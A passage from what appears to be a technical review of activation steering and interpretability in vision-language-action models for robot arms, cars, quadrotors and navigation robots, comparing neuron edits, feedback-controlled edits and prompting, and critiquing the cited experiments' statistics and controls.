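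Tests on a larger model suggest that a hazard can be clearly represented and still have little influence on the plan. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) placed a stationary obstacle in front of a simulated car driven by Alpamayo-1.5, a driving VLA model from NVIDIA. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal image representation detected the obstacle almost perfectly, but 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. On recorded drives, removing the car's past motion from the input changed the planned distance ahead roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras.

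Cercola and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test, in which frontal collisions occurred in about one in four runs without the added obstacle and about four in five with it. Gagvani and colleagues evaluated SMTS only in open loop.

If the link from hazard to braking is that weak, raising the hazard feature may achieve little, and editing the path may work better. While the model was generating the path, Cercola and colleagues pulled it towards a stop short of the obstacle. With the obstacle's exact position supplied from outside the model, this reduced the share of paths that hit the obstacle from 58.1% to 14.5%.

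### Using the features to correct the choice of path

Gagvani and colleagues also found a use for the features that involves no steering. SMTS is far from perfect at predicting the errors of its candidate paths, since the path it selects ranks 16.7th of 50 on average. The researchers therefore trained a small correction module that receives the SAE features, the candidate path and the planner's predicted error for it, and outputs an adjustment r:

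corrected error = predicted error + r

The planner and the SAE stay fixed. With the module, the error of the selected path over five seconds fell by 3.44%, and the path's average rank improved to 15.6. In one example, the original planner would have accelerated from a turning lane into a junction on a red light, while the corrected version remained stationary.

Two controls test how much of the gain comes from the SAE. When the researchers gave the module the raw activation instead of the SAE's features, the error fell by 2.74%. When they replaced the SAE's encoder with an untrained one of the same size and trained it together with the module, the error fell by 2.86%. About four fifths of the gain therefore comes from adding a trained correction, and the SAE contributes the remaining 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. The SAE computes its features from the raw activation, so it cannot add information,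 but it may make the useful part easier for a small module to learn. The results table doesn't report the spread across repeated training runs, so it is hard to judge whether such a small difference is reliable.

The weak agreement doesn't affect the correction module, because the module doesn't depend on labels. Training determines how much each feature counts, whether or not it matches a concept a person can name. For the same reason, an engineer can't use the module to make the car more careful around pedestrians in particular. The module also learns to imitate the recorded driver, so a lower error means a path closer to the driver's, which isn't necessarily safer.

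## Making a robot slower or lower, by editing it or by asking

In the planner of Gagvani and colleagues, knowing which hazards activate a feature did little to help predict how the feature affects braking. Researchers can label the parts of a VLA model another way, using the vocabulary it retains from its origin as a model of images and text. Häon and colleagues used this vocabulary to find neurons associated with words such as "slow" and "low", then held those neurons at a high value while the model ran. They tested the method in simulation on OpenVLA, which has 7 billion weights, and on a real UR5 robot arm controlled by the smaller π0-FAST.

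A VLA model also takes written instructions, so an operator could add the word "slow" to the request. Editing neurons is worthwhile only if it works better than asking, or works where asking fails.

### Reading a neuron as words

Each layer of these models contains a block whose output is a weighted sum:

output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Here aᵢ is the activity of neuron i, which depends on the input. The vector wᵢ is fixed after training and is what the neuron adds to the layer's output when it is active. Häon and colleagues call it a value vector. It has the same length as the final activation from which the model chooses its next token, so they can score it against the vocabulary as if it were that activation:

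score(word) = u · wᵢ

where u is the vector that the model uses to score that word as an output. The words with the highest scores become the neuron's label. For example, one neuron in π0 gives "tough", "strength" and "toughness".

Training a model to control robots could have erased these meanings, since the model now outputs only motor commands. To check, Häon and colleagues sampled ten random neurons from each of the 18 layers of π0 and of PaliGemma, the image-and-text model π0 was built from. They counted a neuron as readable if at least four of its top 30 words followed a common pattern. The two models had similar shares of readable neurons. Action tokens appeared among the top entries in every layer and were most common in the last.

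A neuron's label describes which words the neuron would favour if its output went straight to the end of the network. Later layers usually transform that output first, so even a readable label doesn't establish how the neuron affects the robot. The label also doesn't show which images or instructions activate the neuron.

To edit a concept, Häon and colleagues collect a group of neurons with suitable labels, either by hand or automatically. The automatic method represents each neuron by a weighted average of its top five words, clusters similar neurons, and takes the cluster closest to the target word. Applied to OpenVLA's roughly 352,000 neurons, it produced a group of ten for "up", one of which also has "Down" among its top five words. They then set every neuron in the group S to the same value α, which changes the layer's output by

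Σ (α − aᵢ)wᵢ, summed over the neurons in S

If these neurons' activations are normally close to zero, this edit is nearly the same as adding α times the sum of their value vectors. It is then the usual additive edit, except that the direction comes from the vocabulary instead of labelled recordings, so an engineer can build it without collecting examples of slow and fast movement.

### "Fast" against "slow" in simulation

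The simulated tests used LIBERO-Long, a set of ten multi-step tabletop tasks. Häon and colleagues built "fast" and "slow" groups of 10 or 20 neurons, set them to values between 2 and 20, and ran each task ten times per configuration. The gripper moved 27.73% further on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones, and 148.54% further in the most extreme configuration.

The effect sizes, which are differences in average movement divided by the usual variation, ranged from −0.091 to 1.419. The highest value is a large effect, while the negative value means that in at least one configuration the "fast" neurons produced slightly less movement than the "slow" ones. The paper nevertheless describes the effect as consistent and reports p < 0.001 for all ten matched comparisons. If the effect size uses the same scale as the paired test, a difference of 0.091 would need about 1,300 pairs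 to reach p < 0.001, since (3.29/0.091)² ≈ 1,307. Each configuration had only 100 runs, so the test may have counted individual movements within a run, which are not independent of one another.

The paper also doesn't report the unedited model's figure, so we can't tell whether "fast" sped the arm up or "slow" held it back. It reports no random-neuron control for the simulation. Nor does it report task success, so an arm that misses a mug and sweeps around the table would count as moving more.

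In a further test, most of the effect came from neurons in the later half of the network's layers. The average displacement was 0.098 with "up" neurons from all layers, 0.086 with those from the later half only, and 0.007 with those from the earlier half. The displacement was measured along an axis called Y, but other work on LIBERO uses y for a horizontal direction and z for height. Unless Häon and colleagues named the axes differently, these figures do not show that the arm went up.

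### The real arm

π0-FAST had never been trained on this particular robot setup and could not do the tasks without further training. Häon and colleagues therefore recorded their own demonstrations and fine-tuned a separate model for each task. In one, the arm puts a toy penguin in a basket. They recorded 75 demonstrations, 25 each at low, medium and high carrying height. In the other, it puts a toy seal on a blue or a white plate, with 120 demonstrations split evenly between slow, medium and fast. The instructions in the training data never mentioned height or speed.

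For each concept, the researchers picked the six neurons whose top ten words contained the most keywords, and set those neurons to 10. These groups only loosely match the behaviour the researchers wanted. The keywords for the "slow" group were "slow" and "safe", and three of its six neurons have "safe" words at the top of their lists and nothing about speed. Two of the six "fast" neurons likewise concern "risk", and two of the six "low" neurons also have "high" among their top ten words.

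Häon and colleagues compared the edits with three baselines, using ten runs each: the unedited model, a group of six random neurons also set to 10, and extra words in the prompt. Editing the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and editing the "slow" neurons produced the smallest steps. Editing the random neurons made little difference, which is good evidence that the choice of neurons mattered, although only one random group was tested. Editing the "high" and "fast" neurons gave results much like the unedited model's. The researchers suggest that the model may already represent its normal movement as high and fast.

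The height result is stronger evidence than the speed result. In the height test, the edited model controlled the arm, and the researchers measured how high the gripper went. In the speed test, they computed the actions of all the variants at each step but carried out only those of the unedited model. Every variant therefore received the same images, but the test was open-loop, so it measured how far the edited model would have moved next from positions the unedited model had reached. If the arm had moved slowly, it would have reached each point later and the model would have received different images, so it might have sped up again or stalled. Captions on Häon and colleagues' project page describe the arm doing the task faster with "fast" neurons active and slower with "slow" ones, but these demonstrations include no measurements, and the caption for "fast" fits poorly with the result in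 the paper.

The fine-tuning data also helped. Each model's demonstrations included the ways of moving that the researchers later tried to bring out, so the edit may have selected one of several learned movements. The arm test didn't cover whether the "slow" neurons would slow an arm whose demonstrations all ran at one speed, which is important for a developer with an existing robot. It also didn't cover transfer to new tasks, since each edit ran on the task its model had been fine-tuned for, with the objects in roughly the same places.

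Häon and colleagues warn that the meaning of value vectors can shift "across models, tasks, and time", so a vector associated with "up" in one context may behave differently in another. They add that a group of vectors can combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", which would look the same in a test that measures only speed.

### A later test of the "up" neurons

Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, tried the same kind of edit and measured whether the robot still completed its tasks. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant of OpenVLA, on ten simulated tasks with 50 starting positions each. They set the activations of 20 "up" neurons to 10 or 20 and compared this with adding the word "high" to the prompt. They measured carrying height on two of the tasks, both of which involve moving a bowl.

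| Method | Change in carrying height | Success on these two tasks | Success on the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 mm | 99% | 96% |
| "High" in the prompt | about +2 mm | 100% | 96% |
| "Up" neurons at 10 | about −7 mm | 88% | 63% |
| "Up" neurons at 20 | no successful runs to measure | 0% | 2% |

At a setting of 10, the edit lowered the bowl slightly and caused a third of the other tasks to fail. At 20, the robot could do almost nothing. The prompt didn't harm the other tasks, but it barely lowered the bowl.

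This is consistent with the UR5 result, where "high" also failed, and it does not test the successful "low" and "slow" edits. But it undermines the claim that the method generalises across models, because OpenVLA-OFT is closely related to the model in the original simulation. It also shows why the missing success rates matter. On a robot, the safe range for α may be narrow, and a fixed value applies equally while the arm is reaching, lifting and placing, which is why researchers later tried to adjust the edit during the movement.

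The robot was able to carry the bowl higher. Tcheng and Zhu trained small updates to the weights, with only 256 adjustable numbers, by rewarding the robot for carrying the bowl high in successful runs. One update raised the bowl by 65 mm but reduced success on the other eight tasks to 54%. When they scaled that update to 60% of its size, it still raised the bowl by 32 mm, and success on those tasks recovered to 93%. The training took 12,800 simulated runs, whereas choosing neurons by their labels takes none.

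### Why adding a word does so little

In the UR5 experiments, the prompt baseline put keywords in front of the usual instruction, such as "low place penguin in basket" or "slow safe place seal on blue plate". Häon and colleagues found that this had less effect than intervening on the neurons. However, the fine-tuning data put the prompt at a disadvantage. All 75 penguin demonstrations had the same instruction, so the model could ignore the text during fine-tuning without making more mistakes. In the seal task, the instructions varied only in the colour of the plate.

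Larger training sets have a milder form of the same problem. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot recording usually has one instruction throughout. The instruction identifies the task, and the images are enough to determine each movement, so the model gets little practice with words about how to do something.

They tested this by letting five models fail at simulated tasks and then rerunning the same situations. Some reruns added a written correction, such as an instruction to move the gripper further left, and others added its opposite. If the models followed the text, the gripper should end up further in the correction's direction with the correction than with its opposite. This happened in about 53% of cases, where chance is 50%. For the three general-purpose models, which include π0, 12.8% of failed runs succeeded when rerun with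 the correction and 11.8% with its opposite. Changing only the random seed led to success in 28.2%.

Park and colleagues added short descriptions of each stage of the movement to existing recordings. After training on these, the models moved in the stated direction more often, about 84% of the time. But they improved only on the kind of instruction in the new data. When the text specified which end of a carrot to grasp, the models still chose the right end about as often as they would by chance. When it described an invisible barrier, every run that otherwise succeeded passed over the barrier.

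A robot's network can represent a request even when the robot doesn't act on it. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), simple classifiers could read the requested object from the models' activations, yet the robots mostly picked up the object they had learned to pick up in that scene. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports the same habit and tries to counter it by mixing the model's actions with those of a policy that receives no instruction. If a concept is present but has too little influence, editing the model to strengthen it might also work where another instruction would not.

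### Opposite requests to driving models

Several driving VLA models accept requests from passengers, such as to slow down or stay behind a lorry. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the models obey them. A single successful request is weak evidence, because a car told to turn left might have turned left anyway. *Language2Drive* therefore runs each scene twice from the same starting conditions, with two feasible but incompatible instructions, such as "Turn left at this intersection" and "Go straight through this intersection". A model gets credit for the pair only if it fulfils both, so a car that always turns left would score 50% on single requests but 0% on pairs.

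The main test has 64 such pairs in the driving simulator CARLA, each in three wordings, which makes 384 runs per model. A run succeeds only if the model fulfills the whole request. For example, the car must keep to a speed limit over the whole marked stretch, and stopping before the stretch counts as a failure. The six main models fulfilled 118 of 2,304 requests, or about 5%. Only eight of these successes belonged to a pair in which the opposite request also succeeded, so 93.2% of successes were one-sided, which is the paper's headline figure.

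That figure is less damning than it sounds, because it mainly reflects how rarely the models completed the tasks at all. With success this rare, most successes would have no matching success in the other run even if the two runs were independent. The results for one model, LMDrive, are more informative. It fulfilled 14 requests in all three wordings, so it was reliable on those, but it never fulfilled the opposite request as well.

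You et al. also used 30 pairs of requests in 23 scenes reconstructed from real drives. For 21 of the pairs that concern speed, the table gives the median difference in the car's speed between the two requests.

| System | Single requests fulfilled (of 60) | Pairs fulfilled (of 30) | Speed difference | Runs without a collision or leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo2-Super | 8 | 0 | 0.46 km/h | 93% |
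| Alpamayo 1.5 | 7 | 0 | 0.21 km/h | 100% |
| SimLingo | 4 | 1 | 3.51 km/h | 68% |
| AutoVLA | 1 | 0 | 3.54 km/h | 42% |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B | 0 | 0 | 0.48 km/h | 43% |
| Impromptu-VLA | 0 | 0 | 4.36 km/h | 30% |
| OneVL | 0 | 0 | 0.25 km/h | 43% |
| ReCogDrive | 0 | 0 | 0.07 km/h | 33% |

The speed differences for AutoVLA and Qwen-Drive come from 16 and 20 pairs, respectively. Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions but barely changed its speed, whatever the passenger asked for. Impromptu-VLA changed its speed the most but fulfilled none of the passenger's requests, so neither good driving nor a strong reaction to instructions is a reliable sign that a model will follow them.

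Some of these requests specify very narrow speed bands. In one pair, the passenger asks for 19.25–20.75 km/h in one run and 21.25–22.75 km/h in the other, a distinction few passengers would make. A near miss counts the same as ignoring the passenger. The tasks are possible, since a control program with access to the planned route met both requests in every pair. SimLingo's one successful pair had wider bands, 3–7 and 8–12 km/h.

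The best evidence that the models ignore the words comes from a simpler open-loop test on the Waymo recordings that Gagvani and colleagues also used. The test has 241 pairs of opposing requests, either to go slowly or at normal speed, or to stop or go. The four systems fulfilled between 34% and 38% of single requests, so they were capable of the tasks. If a model fulfilled each request 35% of the time independently of the other, it would fulfil both in about 12% of pairs. Three of the systems fulfilled both requests in none of the pairs, and the fourth did so in three pairs. In a larger set of 441 pairs, the two reference paths were on average 3.96 metres apart, while the paths that each model planned for the two requests were only 0.18 to 0.36 metres apart.

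A model can also fail when a request it fulfilled is reworded. At one junction, SimLingo fulfilled "Turn left at this intersection" but failed with "At this intersection, go left". No system in the main test fulfilled both requests of a pair in all three wordings. You et al. ran each test with a single random seed, so some of this variation may be due to chance rather than wording. The results also apply to each model together with the software that passes it the instruction and turns its plan into steering, so a model might do better in another setup.

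Their explanation is similar to that of Park and colleagues. When each recorded scene has one path and one matching instruction, the model can learn the path from the scene alone. SimLingo's training included alternative instructions with matching paths for the same scene, and it was the only system to fulfil a pair in the reconstructed scenes. It fulfilled just one of thirty pairs, so this is only weak evidence for the explanation.

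### What an edit offers that a request does not

The clearest advantage of an edit is that it does not depend on whether training taught the model to act on the word in an instruction. In the penguin task, for example, the instruction never varied in the demonstrations, yet editing the "low" neurons lowered the arm. An edit also has a numerical strength, whereas it is unclear how much slower "slow" should be than "slightly slow". However, the collapse between strengths of 10 and 20 in Tcheng and Zhu's test shows that behavior may not change smoothly as the strength increases.

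Requests transfer between models more easily than edits. An operator can give the same sentence to any VLA model, even if it has no effect on many of them, while the index of a "slow" neuron in π0 is meaningless in OpenVLA. The added word also did no harm in Tcheng and Zhu's test, so a developer loses little by trying it first. But this may give a false sense of safety, because a robot that behaves as usual after being told to be careful gives no sign that the instruction failed. The same concern applies when developers rely on prompts to keep household robots from dangerous actions.

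If a developer can retrain the model, teaching it to respond to words or settings may work better than editing it or prompting it without retraining. *TempoVLA* (2026) trains robot models on demonstrations at varied speeds and gives them a setting that can make the robot faster or slower, unlike the neuron edits on the UR5. *SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving model on detailed descriptions such as "decelerate rapidly and cautiously make a slight right adjustment", and a second model writes these instructions during the drive. The system scored 4.77 points higher than earlier methods on the closed-loop Bench2Drive test and 8.04 points higher on the test's rare situations. Those scores measure how well the car drives, and the Language2Drive results are a reason to check separately whether it follows the instructions.

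How editing compares with asking is still an open question for driving VLA models. Häon and colleagues tested edits only on robot arms, and You and colleagues tested only instructions. Language2Drive's pairs would suit the comparison. An engineer could leave the instruction neutral, run each speed scene once with "slow" neurons active and once with "fast" ones, and count how often the car keeps to both requested speeds. The UR5 edits would also have failed by that standard, because only one edit in each pair of opposites changed the arm's normal behaviour.

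## Adjusting the edit while the robot moves

A fixed edit, such as those of Häon and colleagues, has the same strength throughout the movement, so its effects can add up. Suppose an edit raises an arm an extra centimetre per step, and the engineer wants the arm to carry an object 10 cm higher. The arm reaches that height after ten steps, but the edit keeps raising it, and after thirty steps it is 20 cm too high. An edit that raises the arm by a tenth of the remaining distance at each step also starts at one centimetre, but it weakens as the arm rises. After thirty steps, the arm is within half a centimetre of the target.

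A constant edit can also be too weak, because the model may correct for it once the arm leaves its usual path. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) describes a similar pattern in edited robot models. When these models still failed, their activations either moved only part of the way towards those of successful runs or fell back to those of failed runs.

### A feedback controller for height and speed

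Babu and colleagues recompute the strength of the edit at every step. They edit ten neurons of OpenVLA, which they chose by their vocabulary labels, much as Häon and colleagues did. To steer height, they measure the gripper's actual height c and compare it with a target c*:

e = c* − c

A PID controller, a standard type in industrial machinery, turns this error into the value α for the neurons:

α = 4e + 0.5 × (sum of the errors so far) + 1 × (change in e since the last step)

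The first term pushes harder the further the arm is from the target, the second builds up if the arm stays off target, and the third eases the push when the gap is closing quickly. The researchers keep α between 0 and 20. They set the target height to twice the starting height and the target speed to 30 cm/s, both higher than the unedited robot reached.

This controller responds only to height or speed, not to progress on the task. Babu and colleagues therefore also train a small second network by trial and error, with a reward that combines height or speed with finishing the task. This network sets each of the ten neurons separately.

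The table shows their results averaged over four sets of simulated tasks, with 200 runs per set. The fixed edits use the method of Häon and colleagues.

| Edit | Average height | Success, height test | Average speed | Success, speed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 cm | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s | 71.4% |
| Fixed at 5 | 79.1 cm | 70.8% | 14.4 cm/s | 71.6% |
| Fixed at 10 | 79.0 cm | 71.3% | 14.1 cm/s | 57.9% |
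| Fixed at 20 | 75.6 cm | 27.4% | 12.3 cm/s | 1.9% |
| PID controller | 79.1 cm | 71.0% | 14.3 cm/s | 72.5% |
| Learned controller | 78.7 cm | 73.9% | 14.2 cm/s | 76.1% |

Both controllers preserved task success, but neither made the arm move noticeably higher or faster, which is what they were built to do. A fixed value of 5 preserved success equally well. Babu and colleagues emphasise the comparison with a fixed value of 20, which ruins the tasks.

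The controller's settings may explain part of this. At a typical speed of 14 cm/s, the error is 16 cm/s. The controller probably works in metres per second, which makes its first term only about 0.6. In centimetres per second, that term alone would be 64, far above the cap of 20, and the controller would behave like the fixed edit that almost always failed. The choice of neurons may also matter. Babu and colleagues search for neurons with six direction words, including both "up" and "down", and the PID controller gives all ten selected neurons the same value. If the final set included both "up" and "down" neurons, their effects would partly cancel out.

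The researchers prefer another measure of height, which adds up how far the gripper is above a threshold over the whole run. This total also grows when a run takes longer, as failing runs often do. On a second model, X-VLA, the fixed value of 20 nearly quadrupled the total, although the average height fell by 2 cm and success dropped from 59% to 25%. The learned controller more than doubled the total, also without raising the average height.

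The results on BridgeData V2, another set of tasks, are more encouraging. The PID controller raised average speed from 16.9 to 18.9 cm/s and success from 40% to 46%, while the learned controller raised them to 21.4 cm/s and 49%. A fixed value of 20 reached 25.2 cm/s but succeeded in only 15% of runs. Feedback gave a better compromise between speed and success than this strong fixed edit, but without results for weaker fixed values, it is unclear whether feedback was necessary.

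The learned controller's higher success rate is also weak evidence for concept steering. Babu and colleagues train a separate controller for each task and reward it for completing that task, so it may simply have learned to correct the model's mistakes. They do not report results for a controller that acts on ten random neurons, a comparison that would help separate the two explanations. They also do not test a learned controller on a task it was not trained for.

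### The smallest edit that satisfies a limit

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, take the measurement from inside the model. They train a linear "observer" to estimate a concept from the activation:

ĉ = w·h + b

Here h is the layer's activation averaged over all image and text positions, and w and b come from labelled runs. The engineer then specifies an allowed range for the concept. If the estimate is inside the range, the model runs unedited. If it is above the upper limit, the edit is

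h′ = h + (c_max − ĉ) w / ‖w‖²

and the same formula with c_min applies below the lower limit. This is the smallest change to h that brings the estimate back to the limit. For example, suppose the observer predicts a lift of 14 cm, the limit is 10 cm, and w = (3, 4), so that ‖w‖² = 25. The edit is −4 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.48, −0.64), which lowers the estimate by 3 × 0.48 + 4 × 0.64 = 4 cm. A fixed edit would lower every estimate by the same amount, including those already within the limit.

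The formula guarantees only that the observer's estimate ends up in the range. Whether the robot stays within the limit depends on how the later layers respond to a shift along w. *ObserverBench* (2026) separates the two and notes that an observer can estimate the distance to a target correctly even when the direction of the edit is unhelpful.

Buurmeijer and colleagues therefore also measured how often the robot made the preferred choice. They used π0.5, a successor to π0, with 100 runs per method in simulation and 50 runs per method for each task on a real arm.

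| Preferred choice | No edit | Prompt | Value vectors | Observer-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These effects are much larger than those of Babu and colleagues, and three of the four come from a real robot. The value vectors are the neuron edits of Häon and colleagues. The edit changed how the robot grasped the mug, and the robot grasped it every time. But in about a quarter of the edited runs, it still put a gripper finger in the coffee.

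The true failure rate could also be as high as about 6%, even with a perfect score in 50 runs. Buurmeijer and colleagues say the method does not guarantee safety. In the blender and oven tests, success meant picking up an object, and the researchers did not test whether the robot finished the job.

In another test, the robot had to lift objects by no more than 10 cm, or by at least 20 cm. The edit greatly increased how often it kept to these limits, while prompting had almost no effect. Clipping, which alters the commanded movement before the robot carries it out, also led to a large increase, although the lower limit needed a 4 cm margin. An engineer can therefore use clipping, the simpler method, to control height. An internal edit is more useful for choices such as between a fork and a banana, where no single motor command corresponds to the unwanted behaviour.

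The timing of such an edit also matters. Buurmeijer and colleagues point out that a future grasp may not be readable from the activations early in a run, and that later edits cannot undo a choice the robot has already made. To be useful, an observer would have to detect the fork before the gripper closes on it.

The observers were fitted on runs of the unedited model, and the edit was tested on new runs. For the mug, the unedited model grasped the handle in only 7 of 50 runs, so the method can work with few examples of the preferred behaviour. The tests show that the edit transfers to new runs of the same task, but not whether it transfers to other tasks or objects. Replacing the metal fork with a metal spoon would show whether the edit covers metal objects or only that fork. The comparison also doesn't include an edit along a random direction with the same feedback rule.

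### Directions built on one task and used on another

In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) do test transfer between tasks. World action models predict upcoming camera images as well as the robot's actions. The researchers built directions that separate normal runs from runs with a moved camera, a different starting gripper position, or image noise. They then pushed activations from the disturbed runs back towards normal.

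Their fixed edit adds the same vector every time. Their feedback edit has the form

h′ = h + K × (target − v·h) × v

so it pushes only as far as the activation falls short of the target along v. The gain K comes from a standard method of control theory, which balances the remaining error against the size of the edit and takes into account how each layer passes a change on to the next.

The table shows success rates for the model Cosmos-Policy. Each figure comes from 120 runs across four tasks, none of which supplied the direction.

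| Disturbance | No edit | Fixed edit | Feedback edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | 49.2% | 50.8% | 59.2% |
| Different gripper start | 65.0% | 62.5% | 75.8% |
| Noisy image | 24.2% | 65.0% | 55.0% |

The improvement for noisy images is large and clearly transfers. The fixed edit did better than feedback on these images, which Hong and colleagues attribute to how clearly the model separates noisy from clean images. The gains of about ten points in the other two rows could be due to chance, given the number of runs.

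However, Hong and colleagues selected the tasks by grouping those whose activations already seemed to represent a disturbance in the same way, and they know of no method for predicting which tasks will do so. On another model, LingBot-VA, the disturbances were hard to separate and neither edit helped much. With noisy images, the fixed edit reduced success from 59% to 38%, while the feedback edit reduced it only to 56%.

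Feedback cannot make up for editing the wrong part of the network. On real robots, *SteerAct* reports an average success rate of 52.2% for edits to the model's encoder and 33.3% for edits to the part that generates actions.

### Learned edits for a team of quadrotors

A controller can also learn the edit from the robot's surroundings. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, apply this to small flying robots. The original network steers each of eight quadrotors to its goal while avoiding obstacles and the other robots. An SAE splits an activation of only 30 numbers into features, and the researchers select those that correlate with the behaviour they want to change. A second network then edits each selected feature z at every step:

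z′ = mz + c

A network learns by trial and error when to amplify a feature (m) and when to add to it (c). The researchers trained one network for each of three goals and tested it in simulation on 1,000 random layouts.

| Goal | Measure | No edit | Learned edit | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a set speed and direction | Velocity error | 0.322 m/s | 0.085 m/s | 99.0% → 98.7% |
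| Fly in a square formation | Relative distance error | 0.280 | 0.086 | 99.5% → 98.5% |
| Stay out of view of cameras | Sightings per run | 3,597 | 1,151 | 99.1% → 96.5% |

Inserting the SAE without edits left the formation error at 0.284, so the improvement comes from the edits. A fixed edit to a single feature reduced the velocity error only to 0.305 m/s, and an adapted version of Buurmeijer and colleagues' method reduced it to 0.294 m/s.

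The layouts were new, but each controller kept the goal it had trained for, so this is again transfer to new inputs. In the camera test, the share of runs with a collision rose from 0.9% to 3.5%, an increase that the headline result does not include.

It is doubtful whether these edits act on concepts at all. The original network had never encountered surveillance cameras, so it had no reason to represent them. Das and colleagues chose features related to sideways motion, speed and clearance, and gave the second network the distances to the camera zones directly. That network acts as an additional controller that steers the robot by adjusting those features. This may be a good way to adapt a robot, but it provides little evidence about whether an engineer can name a feature and predict its effect.

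Das and colleagues also moved the formation controller from simulation to four real quadrotors without retraining. They show example flights in which the team stays together around an obstacle, whereas it splits up under the original network, but they give no success rates. An earlier method, *Latent Activation Editing* (2025), targets safety more directly by editing only activations that it flags as unsafe, to prevent collisions. It has also run on real quadrotors.

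### Making a navigation robot reason before it acts

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest measured move from simulation to a real robot. It studies AwareVLN, a model that guides a robot through buildings according to written directions. At each decision, the model either outputs a movement directly or first writes out some reasoning about the situation.

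In simulation with its usual camera, AwareVLN reasoned in 12% of decisions. When the researchers switched to a lower-mounted fisheye camera like the one on their robot, this fell to 3%. They then built a difference-in-means vector from usual-camera decisions with and without reasoning, and added it in one layer at the first word of the output, where the model either starts reasoning or skips it. They tested it on 306 decisions with the fisheye camera.

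| Strength α | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning vector | 20% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| Random vector | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

The random vectors never raised the reasoning rate above the unedited model's 3%. This is the cleanest random-direction control among the robot studies so far, and it shows that the vector's direction matters and that its effect carries over to another camera. The experiment measures only how often the model reasons, not whether the robot then finds its way. It would also be useful to compare the vector with a simpler method. Whether the model reasons depends on its first word, so a developer could force the word that begins the reasoning, without editing any activations.

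Makowski and colleagues ran over 40 trials on the real robot, in 8 scenes with 12 different instructions. Each trial began with the unedited model. If it committed to a wrong route or got stuck in a loop, an operator switched on the vector at α = 3. Success rose from 37.2% without the edit to 74.4% with it, and the edit corrected 59.3% of the failures. These percentages fit 43 trials, with 16 successes without the edit and 16 more among the 27 initial failures.

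This procedure could not have lowered the success rate, because the operator applied the edit only in trials that had already failed. The 74.4% also includes the 16 successes that needed no edit, so the result for the edit itself is 16 successes in 27 trials. Some of those 27 might have succeeded with a second chance and no edit. Makowski and colleagues report no test of this, and no test of a random vector on the real robot. If a second attempt had the same 37.2% chance as the first, about 10 of the 27 would have succeeded without the edit. The true number could be lower, since these were the harder trials and a robot stuck in a loop may stay in it. It could also be higher if the operator sometimes stepped in before the robot had time to correct itself.

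In a fairer test, the robot would be randomly assigned after each failure to continue unedited, with a random vector, or with the reasoning vector, and the operator would not know which. Applying the edit from the start of some trials would also be useful, because at α = 3 the model should reason in at least 90% of decisions, compared with its usual 12%, which could slow the robot or disrupt routes it would otherwise have completed.

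In this experiment, the strength of the edit was fixed, and the operator decided when to switch it on, using knowledge of the correct route that the robot did not have. Makowski and colleagues acknowledge that a robot working alone would need its own way to detect a failure.

Strengthening the safety concept "pedestrian" in a driving planner should make the car brake, and an engineer can check whether it does. The reasoning vector has no such specific effect, because it changes how the model reaches a decision without determining what the decision is. For example, a robot that mistakes a glass door for an open passage may reason about its route and still drive into the door.

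Makowski and colleagues edited named concepts in another navigation model, DualVLN, by increasing the activation of "left" neurons and suppressing "right" ones. Left turns increased by 7.8% and right turns fell by 3.0%, but they tested this in only five simulated runs and did not repeat it on the real robot.

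## Weakening dangerous concepts in household robot models

The navigation robot needed an operator to notice a failure and switch the edit on. A household robot would have to do both by itself, for example when someone asks it to put a can of gasoline on a lit stove. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a method for this, SAFE-Dict, in *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models*. It estimates how strongly dangerous concepts are present in the model's activation and weakens them only if their combined strength passes a threshold.

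They justify the method by arguing that a robot can do far fewer things than a language model can write about, so a short list of dangerous concepts may cover most of the harm a robot could cause.

### A direction for each concept

The first step is to collect the concepts. A vision-language model takes images and instructions from a benchmark and lists the objects that matter for each task, such as "knife" or "lit stove". For each concept, a language model then writes sentences in the style of robot instructions. The sentences for gasoline include requests to refuel a lawnmower and to carry a can to the garage.

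Wen and colleagues run each sentence through the robot model together with an image and store the activation from the last layer. They apply PCA to each concept's activations and use the first component as that concept's direction. By default, they use 128 concepts with 40 sentences each, which gives a dictionary D of 128 directions.

*PaCE* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024) used nearly the same method on language models, with 40,000 concepts and about 30 sentences for each. It removes unwanted concepts completely instead of weakening them.

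Unlike a difference of averages, Wen and colleagues' method doesn't compare the gasoline sentences with sentences without gasoline. If PCA subtracts the average first, as it may have done for the speed vector in the traffic forecaster, it finds the main way the gasoline sentences differ from one another, perhaps pouring versus carrying. Without that subtraction, the direction could mostly reflect what all robot instructions have in common.

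The directions seem to follow their concepts. For seven concepts, the researchers retrieved the ten new examples that activated each direction most strongly, and on average 88% of them matched the concept, compared with 26% for random directions. This is good evidence about what the directions respond to, but in Gagvani and colleagues' driving planner, a feature's response to an image was a poor predictor of the effect of editing that feature.

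### The score and the threshold

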